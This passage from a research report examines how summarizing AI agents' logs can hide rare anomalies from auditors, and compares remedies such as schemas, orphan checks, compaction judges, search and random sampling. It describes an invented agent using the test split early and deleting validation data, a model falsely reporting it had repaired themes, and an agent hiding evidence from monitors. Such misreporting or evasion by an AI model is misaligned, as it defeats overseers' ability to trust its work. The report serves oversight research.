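An invented calculation shows how quickly weak evidence can add up. Suppose a certain kind of click is 5% more likely to come from a click farm than from a tester. One such click multiplies the odds of a click farm by 1.05, which is hardly worth mentioning. If the clicks are independent, 300 of them multiply the odds by

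$$1.05^{300} \approx 2.3 \text{ million}$$

The pattern also remains detectable when many first-stage summaries are incomplete. If half of the 300 summaries leave out the relevant detail at random, the other 150 still multiply the odds by about 1,500. But the line about the test split appears only once, so a single omission removes all the evidence.

The second stage still depends on the details that the first-stage summaries keep. It could easily add up the photographs that the agent in the invented log deleted from the validation set, but only if those summaries had a heading for removed data. When 40 summarizers share a preference about what to leave out, they can remove an entire pattern that random omissions would leave partly intact.

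### What a completeness score can hide

Suppose one interaction in 1,000 contains an anomaly, and the summarizer omits every anomaly but makes no other mistakes. Then 99.9% of its summaries will be complete, but the auditor will find no anomalies in any of them.

More generally, let *a* be the share of interactions with an anomaly, *s* the share of those whose summaries keep it, and *c* the share of complete summaries among all the others. Treat a summary as incomplete if it omits an anomaly, and as complete if it keeps one. Then

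$$\text{completeness} = (1-a)\,c + a\,s$$

With *a* = 0.001, changing *s* from 0 to 1 raises the total by 0.1 percentage points, so a completeness score of 98% is compatible with either value. Anthropic's figure shows that the summaries were good enough for most decisions about harm, but it doesn't measure how well they retained rare items.

Enlarging a random sample is a slow way to find rare anomalies. If one interaction in 1,000 is anomalous, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. To be 95% confident that the summarizer keeps at least 90% of anomalies, an auditor has to check at least 29 and find that it kept them all, because a summarizer that kept only 90% would still keep all 29 about 5% of the time. Finding 29 anomalies at random would take about 29,000 interactions, so it is faster to plant them. Anthropic's staged attacks serve this purpose, but only for the harms its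 staff thought of.

Checking the system's alarms can also miss harms that the summaries left out. Sumers and colleagues compared the system's harm ratings with human reviewers' judgments, but a reviewer who saw no sign of harm in a usage report had no reason to open the original interactions. If the summaries had left out a harm, the reviewer would probably have agreed that there was none. Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to read some of the cases that a detector did not flag, so they can estimate how much it misses.

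In legal work, an agent can score well on average and still rarely produce the flawless document a reader needs. Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, tested agents on 1,251 legal assignments. Half of these had at least 57 criteria, such as a deadline or an amount that the finished document must get right. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 82.8% of all the criteria, but met every criterion in only 148 assignments. Adding a set of legal procedures and automatic checks raised the share of criteria met to 90.2%, which cut errors by more than 40%, but the number of flawless assignments rose only to 150. With GPT-5.5, the same additions raised that number from 47 to 137, so a better average sometimes does bring more flawless work.

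### When a summary replaces the source

Geng and Liu also tested whether summaries help an agent that still has the original documents. They gave an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini a tool that provided a stored summary of each document. If agents struggle with long assignments because they lack an overview, the tool should have helped most on the assignments with the most to read.

Giving the agent summaries alongside the original documents did not improve its scores overall. The changes in score centred on zero and leaned slightly negative, with no trend toward larger benefits in longer assignments. Accuracy still declined as the amount of source text grew. The sharpest losses came in tasks that required going through facts row by row to identify, extract or compare them. Geng and Liu explain that the agent treated the summaries as a shorter version of the documents, instead of using them to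 find the right place in the originals.

The test covered one small model, and the average effect was close to zero. But much of an auditor's work is checking facts row by row. Someone checking whether the agent in the invented log used the right data in all 40 runs would need 40 separate facts, and a good overview might mention only the usual practice.

Anthropic's reviewers used summaries to decide which original interactions to open. Citations make this quick, but they lead only to interactions that the summarizer selected as representative. Unusual interactions are by definition not representative, so reviewers are more likely to find them in the random sample.

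### Planted errors in research reports

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how well an auditor can check a report against different kinds of records. DiscoveryAgent is a research system that saves every step as a checkpoint. Each checkpoint links a written report on the step to any code and data the step produced, and a separate memory document summarizes the findings so far. The researchers compared DiscoveryAgent with Kosmos, another AI scientist, and with a general coding agent, after all three had worked on classifying stars whose brightness varies.

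The researchers took 50 claims from each system's results and altered 25 of them to make the research look better. They repeated this with five different selections. The auditor, an agent based on GPT-5.6-Sol, had to identify the altered claims.

With DiscoveryAgent's full record, the auditor achieved an F1 score of 0.965. With only the altered reports, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. An auditor that rejected all 50 claims would score 0.667, so these low scores mean that it missed most of the false ones. An exaggerated result can look plausible to a reader who has nothing to compare it with.

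The auditor also did worse with the full records of the other two systems than with DiscoveryAgent's. The researchers describe four false claims that it often missed when using those records.

| Change to the report | Audits that caught it | Why the evidence was hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Data coverage in one band of light raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | A summary only pointed to another file with the true figure |
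| Confusion between two rare classes lowered from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | The true figure was in notebook output, not in the main table |
| Scores for rare classes inflated | 7 of 9 | Several summaries mixed results from different versions of the model |
| Warning removed about using the validation set both to choose and to evaluate a model | 0 of 3 | The evidence was spread over separate experiments |

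In the first three cases, the report contained a wrong number that the auditor could look up. In the last, the report was missing a qualification, and an auditor had to realize that one belonged there. None of the three audits caught this omission, which is the case closest to the line about the test split, though three audits are very few.

A real incident had a better outcome. The researchers had told DiscoveryAgent not to use the test data in a project on the effects of protein mutations. An auditing agent traced some stored predictions to a download of that data and identified the round when it happened. The researchers then restored the last checkpoint before the download, blocked such downloads and reran the later rounds. They could do this because the record still contained the download and the earlier state of the project.

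The researchers also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 errors. The other four also had the checkpoints and an auditing agent, and found an average of 3.5. The groups are tiny, and the study can't separate the agent's effect from that of the checkpoints.

### Limits of checking against the record

An auditor who has the record can still miss errors. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested a program that traces every number in a scientific report to its source. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their results file or log, but none of the 25 results that were wrong in the same way in all three. A language model flagged 23 of those 25, apparently because it could judge whether a result made sense. Tracing also can't detect an omission in a summary, because there is no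 statement to trace.

Models can also accept unsupported claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model decide whether the log supported claims from agents' final messages, then checked 99 of its decisions by hand. They found 63 of the claims unsupported, and the model had accepted 37 of these. The sample was harder than average because it contained only claims that simple matching rules could not settle, but the researchers still considered the model too unreliable to draw any conclusions from its verdicts.

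Length makes the task harder too. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models the records of 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The models had to find the decision that needed checking and point to the evidence. Three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence 66.7% of the time on average in the shortest third of the sessions, and 42.2% of the time in the longest third. Grouping the record by activity, with links to the original text, raised the figure for the longest sessions by 10.8 percentage points. A program did the grouping by fixed rules, without writing any summaries.

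These results complicate any comparison between summaries and full records. If an auditor would have overlooked the line about the test split in 600,000 tokens of log, omitting it from a summary makes no practical difference. An auditor may also be more likely to notice the line in a summary that keeps it than in the full log.

### No direct test of planted anomalies

No published study appears to have planted unflagged anomalies in long logs, summarized the logs in layers and measured how many anomalies reached the top summary. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis with language models, stresses that a log summary is useful only if it stays faithful to concrete evidence. It also notes that people still score some of these outputs by hand, because automatic measures don't capture correctness well.

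A small experiment in *MaSRead* (2026) used similar material. A model with 1.7 billion parameters read a log of ten temperatures, nine near 20°C and one of 87.6°C. When the researchers asked whether anything was notable, the model pointed out the spike. When they replaced the spike with 20.5°C, it reported no anomalies. But the log was short, the odd value was conspicuous, and the model didn't have to write a summary.

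The studies by Zahn and Chana and by Wang and colleagues are closer in method, but the planted items were constraints on the agent's work, not anomalies.

A direct test could pair logs as *trajectory-judge* does. Researchers would take 100 real logs and make a copy of each with one added line, such as the early look at the test data. They would summarize all 200 in the same way and give each summary to an auditor who doesn't know which logs contain the added line. If the auditor objected to 40 summaries of the altered logs and 35 of the originals, the added line would account for only five of the 40. Giving other auditors the full logs would show how many anomalies the summaries had lost and how many the auditors would have missed anyway.

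## Ways to keep rare items within reach

Nobody can say how many anomalies a given summary tree loses until someone runs that test. But developers have built ways to store details before a summarizer drops them, check a finished summary for gaps, or return to the original record.

### Storing chosen facts before summarizing

A system can copy certain kinds of item out of the record and keep them where later summaries can't change them, as Wang and colleagues do with a list of user constraints. Petrov and colleagues apply the idea more broadly in xmemory, a memory system their company sells. It relies on a *schema*, a list of the kinds of thing to remember and the fields to fill in for each. For a software project, the fields might be a component, the database it uses and the status of that choice. If a user mentions trying Postgres, finding it too slow and switching to Redis, the system stores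 Redis as active and Postgres as rejected.

To extract a record, a model first decides whether the text contains an item of a listed kind, then which fields the text mentions, and then what their values are. A program checks each result for problems such as an invalid date or an empty required field, and the model retries only the part that failed. If the text gives no value, the system stores "unknown" instead of a guess.

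The retries matter because a record is usable only if every field is right. A model that fills in each field correctly 97% of the time gets all 20 fields of a record right in 0.97²⁰, or 54%, of cases. If the checks catch every error and a second attempt is independent of the first, this rises to (1 − 0.03²)²⁰, or 98%.

In practice, checks miss some errors. In a test on insurance claims, xmemory got every field right in 90.4% of the items it extracted, but only 62.7% of claims were right from beginning to end. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the general-purpose models, scored 89.2% and 61.7%, so xmemory's extra steps made little difference. They may have helped more in a test with changing facts, such as job moves and a company's change of name, where xmemory had an F1 score of 97.1% and rival memory products scored 80.2% to 87.2%. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their tests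 around structured facts and that the rivals might do better with other settings.

For the invented training log, a schema could require a record each time the agent reads data, with fields for the run, the part of the dataset and the purpose. The line about the test split would become "run 23, test split, to compare runs", and a program could list every use of the test split before run 40 finished. If the dataset field allows only "training", "validation" or "test", the model can't replace "test" with a vaguer term like "held-out data".

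Whoever writes the schema needs to foresee only the kind of fact an anomaly will appear in, not the anomaly itself. A field for the name of each image file would preserve the name of the file with the wrong labels, even though nobody knew about the labels at the time. But the system may ignore anything the schema has no field for, so without a field for removed data, the photographs that the agent deleted from the validation set will be missing from every record. Someone can add a field later, but the system can fill it in for past runs only if the original text still exists. Like append-only notes, the stored records also preserve any mistake that gets past the checks.

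### Looking for gaps in a finished summary

A program can also compare a summary with a list of what it should contain and put back whatever is missing. Morrissey (2026), in *ReadingMachine*, describes a system that does this for large collections of documents:

1. A user writes research questions. A model reads every document in pieces of about 3,500 characters and extracts the claims that bear on the questions. It then reads each document as a whole, as far as the context window allows, and adds claims that span several passages.
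2. The system sorts the claims into themes, and the model summarizes each theme.
3. The model compares each summary with the claims assigned to it. Morrissey calls a claim that the summary doesn't represent an *orphan*.
4. The model rewrites the summary to include the orphans.
5. The model revises the themes in light of the new summaries, and the system sorts, summarizes and checks again until the themes are stable.

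Morrissey ran the system on 152 documents about industrial policy, from which it extracted 17,752 claims. The check found 14,008 orphans in the first round (79% of the claim total) and 15,657 in the fifth (88%). A claim can belong to several themes, so some may have been counted more than once.

Morrissey expected high counts for two reasons. The check's instructions are deliberately strict, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed claim. The system also rewrites each theme's summary from scratch in every round, so it loses the orphans it had just put back. The model also seems to write more abstract summaries when the claims are many and varied, so a summary may cover a claim in terms too general for the check to recognize.

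This last kind of orphan can be a loss for an auditor. A summary that mentions "comparisons on held-out data" covers the line about the test split only in general terms, and a strict check would be right to flag it. But the system counts orphans before it reinserts them, so the counts don't show how much was still missing after the last reinsertion. Morrissey did not measure this.

When the model reinserted large numbers of orphans into the text, about a third of the citations disappeared. Morrissey then gave it a list of the missing citations and told it to put them back, but it restored only about a third of those. It did better when it had to specify individual sentences to add or replace and a program made the changes. In another step, when told to split themes that had become too large, the model sometimes left them unchanged and reported that it had repaired them.

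The run took about 14 hours and cost about $300. The result is tens of thousands of words long because the method requires it to represent thousands of separate claims. Staff at Oxfam America found it coherent, but nobody has formally evaluated it.

The check compares summaries with extracted claims, not with the original documents, so it can't flag the line about the test split as an orphan if the model didn't extract that line in the first step. The model would likely extract it when asked "How did the agent use its data?" but might not when asked "Which model designs worked best?"

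### Testing a compaction against the agent's next steps

In Slipstream, a system built by Chen and colleagues, an agent keeps working from its full context while another model call writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken two to four more steps on average. Since the agent took these steps without the summary, a judge model can use them to check it. The judge looks at whether the summary contains the facts that the steps relied on and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary before the agent uses it.

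In one of the failures that motivated this design, an agent was looking for a first name and had three candidates: Tom, Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as still to be checked, and the agent never went back to Tom, the correct answer. With its full context, the agent would have checked Tom next, and a judge comparing that step with the summary could have noticed that Tom was missing. Omissions like this caused about 90% of the compaction failures in the study.

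Slipstream raised accuracy over ordinary compaction in all 12 settings tested, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. The check appears to be responsible, because accuracy was about the same as with ordinary compaction when the agent kept working but the system accepted every summary. The judge rejected 1.0% to 3.5% of summaries in web searches and 5.4% to 8.5% in software repairs.

The few steps available were usually enough to reveal a compaction error that changed the agent's behaviour. In web searches, all such errors first showed within two steps, and in software repairs, 88% showed within three. But these figures exclude omissions that never changed the agent's behaviour. In the invented log, the agent's next steps after 355,000 tokens would probably be the same with or without the line about the test split, so the judge would accept a summary that omits it.

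The judge also couldn't notice the line on its own, because it reads only the summary and the new steps. Together these are about 4% to 7% as long as the full context, so the check takes little compute. An auditor, however, would need a judge that also reads the old context and is told to look for irregularities.

### Searching the record once there is a question

If the full record is kept, a summary doesn't have to include every detail needed to answer later questions. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long text as a variable in a programming session. The model initially receives only basic information about the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, extract passages and send them to further model calls, each with its own question. The results are stored in other variables, so the main model's context stays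 short.

The researchers compared this with other ways of using GPT-5. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | Code only | Code and further model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about software | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research questions on 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Classifying entries and combining the results | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
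| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

GPT-5's context window was too small for many of the inputs in the first two rows, which explains some of its low scores there. To save money, the researchers used the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write the compaction summaries, so a better summarizer might have narrowed the gap.

Code alone, without further model calls, was nearly enough for the research questions, whose answers come from a few documents, but it did worse when the model had to interpret almost every line. Without those calls, one of the models tested had to rely on keywords. Dubois and colleagues had similar trouble when they searched agents' logs for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find refusals. The search found a few but missed others that used different words.

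In the invented log, a search for "test split" would find the line from the 23rd run, but would miss it if the agent had written that it "tried the models on the last 1,000 photographs". A separate model call for each of the 60 chunks could catch either wording, much like the way Dou and colleagues read legal cases chunk by chunk.

With GPT-5 and further model calls, the average cost per question ranged from $0.11 to $0.99 across the four tasks. Some runs cost far more because the model kept searching without finding an answer. Letting the calls make calls of their own raised GPT-5's score on pairs to 76.0 but lowered another model's score on classifying entries. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with the open models DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper levels of calls led to redundant work, badly formatted output and long delays.

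Every task in these studies begins with a question. Search therefore suits an auditor who has already heard about the wrongly labelled image file, but not one who has no reason to look for it.

### Reading everything and asking what looks wrong

An auditor without a specific question can give a model the whole record and ask it to report anything odd. The best evidence on how well this works comes from documents with planted contradictions. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025) had financial experts edit reports and books so that, for example, a total no longer matched its table. They then asked models to list every inconsistency they could find, without being told what the experts had changed. GPT-5 found 64% of the changes.

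Newer models do better. *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), from Kensho, the company behind the study, reports 76% for GPT-5.5. The model found 92% of the changes in labour statistics reports but 60% in bond disclosures, which are longer. Models also had more trouble with evidence that appears late in a document. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues point out that leading models can reliably find a single stated fact in more than a million tokens when asked for it.

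Half the documents in this test have fewer than about 35,000 tokens, and the invented log is 17 times that long. The line about the test split is also a different kind of problem. Unless the agent's instructions prohibited early use of the test data, the line contradicts nothing else in the log, and the model has to recognize it as a violation of good practice.

Open-ended reading can find problems that nobody planted. Lovering and colleagues judged 136 of GPT-5's 196 suggestions about 50 research papers to be real inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. Most of these inconsistencies were minor, but a person can usually check a suggestion quickly.

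Repeating the reading should help. If each reading had an independent 76% chance of finding a flaw, two readings would find it 94% of the time. The gain may be smaller in practice, because a flaw that one reading misses may also be hard for the next one to find. Kensho's *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), a web page about the same study, describes how the researchers used several models, some more than once, to check drafts of their own paper. The models found five inconsistencies but missed a table with its columns in the wrong order, which the researchers found themselves.

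The wording of the request can matter more than the number of readings. Shin (2026) wrote 64 short descriptions of chest scans for *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. Each mentioned a small growth in the lung and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung. When the instructions asked for all significant findings, four models reported the emergency practically every time. When the instructions asked for a detailed assessment of the growth, the models mentioned the emergency in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

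Shin then tested three larger models on 24 of the descriptions. With a narrow request, GPT-5 left out the emergency in every usable answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro left it out in at least 91% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%. In another test, a single narrow question produced the shortest answers and almost no mentions of the emergency. Some models mentioned it more often when further questions about the growth led to longer answers.

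A request to summarize an agent's progress is also a narrow task, so a summarizer may leave out an irregularity that it could have recognized. Shin gave a second model each short description and the narrow report, and told it to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. The second model caught the emergency in all 24 cases, while the first model alone caught none. On 24 similar descriptions without an emergency, the second model raised three false alarms.

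These descriptions are far shorter than a log, and any doctor would recognize the emergencies. A second reader would probably miss more in 600,000 tokens of routine work. But the result supports searching for irregularities in a separate model call that doesn't also write the summary.

A model asked to find irregularities can also invent them. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of 60 academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. Some errors were absurd, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". The model found 21 of 36 errors when it received one, three or seven papers at a time. With batches of eight, it found four of 144 and reported errors that did not exist, including a "telepathic squirrel".

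Length probably doesn't explain this collapse, since a batch of eight papers is hardly longer than a batch of seven. The model had to fetch the papers from web addresses, and Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that it may have failed without reporting it. Whatever the cause, a program can catch this sort of fabrication by checking that each passage the model quotes appears in the record.

### Reading random passages

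An auditor can also read a random sample of the record. This doesn't depend on a summarizer's preferences or on a list of known problems. Suppose the auditor picks six of the invented log's 60 chunks at random, which is 60,000 tokens of reading. If *m* chunks contain evidence of a flaw, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{60-m}{6}}{\binom{60}{6}}$$

For the line about the test split, *m* is 1 and the chance is 6/60, or 10%. For a flaw that shows in ten chunks, it is

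$$1 - \frac{50}{60}\cdot\frac{49}{59}\cdot\frac{48}{58}\cdot\frac{47}{57}\cdot\frac{46}{56}\cdot\frac{45}{55} \approx 68\%$$

Sampling works best for slow, repeated problems. If the agent's deletions of validation photographs appear in 40 different chunks, the sample is almost certain to include one. Sampling is a poor way to find a single line, because the auditor would have to read 57 of the 60 chunks to have a 95% chance of including the one about the test split. For the flaw in ten chunks, reading 15 would be enough. All these figures assume that the auditor recognizes the problem on seeing it.

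The 60 first-pass summaries also total 60,000 tokens. Reading them gives the auditor a better chance of seeing the line than reading the random sample, as long as the summarizer has more than a 10% chance of keeping it. But the auditor can't know that chance without comparing some summaries with the original chunks, and a random sample provides chunks for the comparison. The sample also complements the citations in monitoring summaries. If the auditor draws the sample after the work is finished, an agent with something to hide can't know which passages to keep free of evidence.

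Dubois and colleagues suggest adding to a random sample by choosing logs of different lengths, runs that nearly reached a limit, and tasks where repeated attempts had very different scores. These additions improve the odds of finding a problem if the auditor has guessed correctly where problems occur, and the random part of the sample still covers everything else. Reading roughly five messages before and after a suspicious moment can be more useful than reading the whole log.

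### Losses and costs compared

The table sets out which losses each method can prevent or reveal, and at what cost.

| Remedy | Losses it addresses | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store listed kinds of fact before summarizing | Omission and smoothing of those facts | Kinds of fact that nobody listed, and errors in extraction | Work on the schema and several model calls per passage |
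| Check the summary for missing claims and reinsert them | Omission and smoothing after extraction | Claims that the model never extracted | About $300 and 14 hours for 152 documents, and a very long summary |
| Test a compaction against the agent's next steps | Omission, smoothing and fabrication that affect those steps | Anything the agent doesn't soon need | Extra computing capacity, though tasks finished 11% to 40% sooner |
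| Search the stored record | All three, once someone has a question | Problems that nobody asks about, and unexpected wording | Storage, and on average $0.11 to $0.99 per question with GPT-5 |
| Have a model read the whole record | All three, because the model doesn't rely on the summary | About a quarter of planted inconsistencies in much shorter documents | A full reading of the record and time to check false alarms |
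| Read random passages | All three, in the passages read | A single line 90% of the time, with a sample of one-tenth | 60,000 tokens of reading for the invented log |
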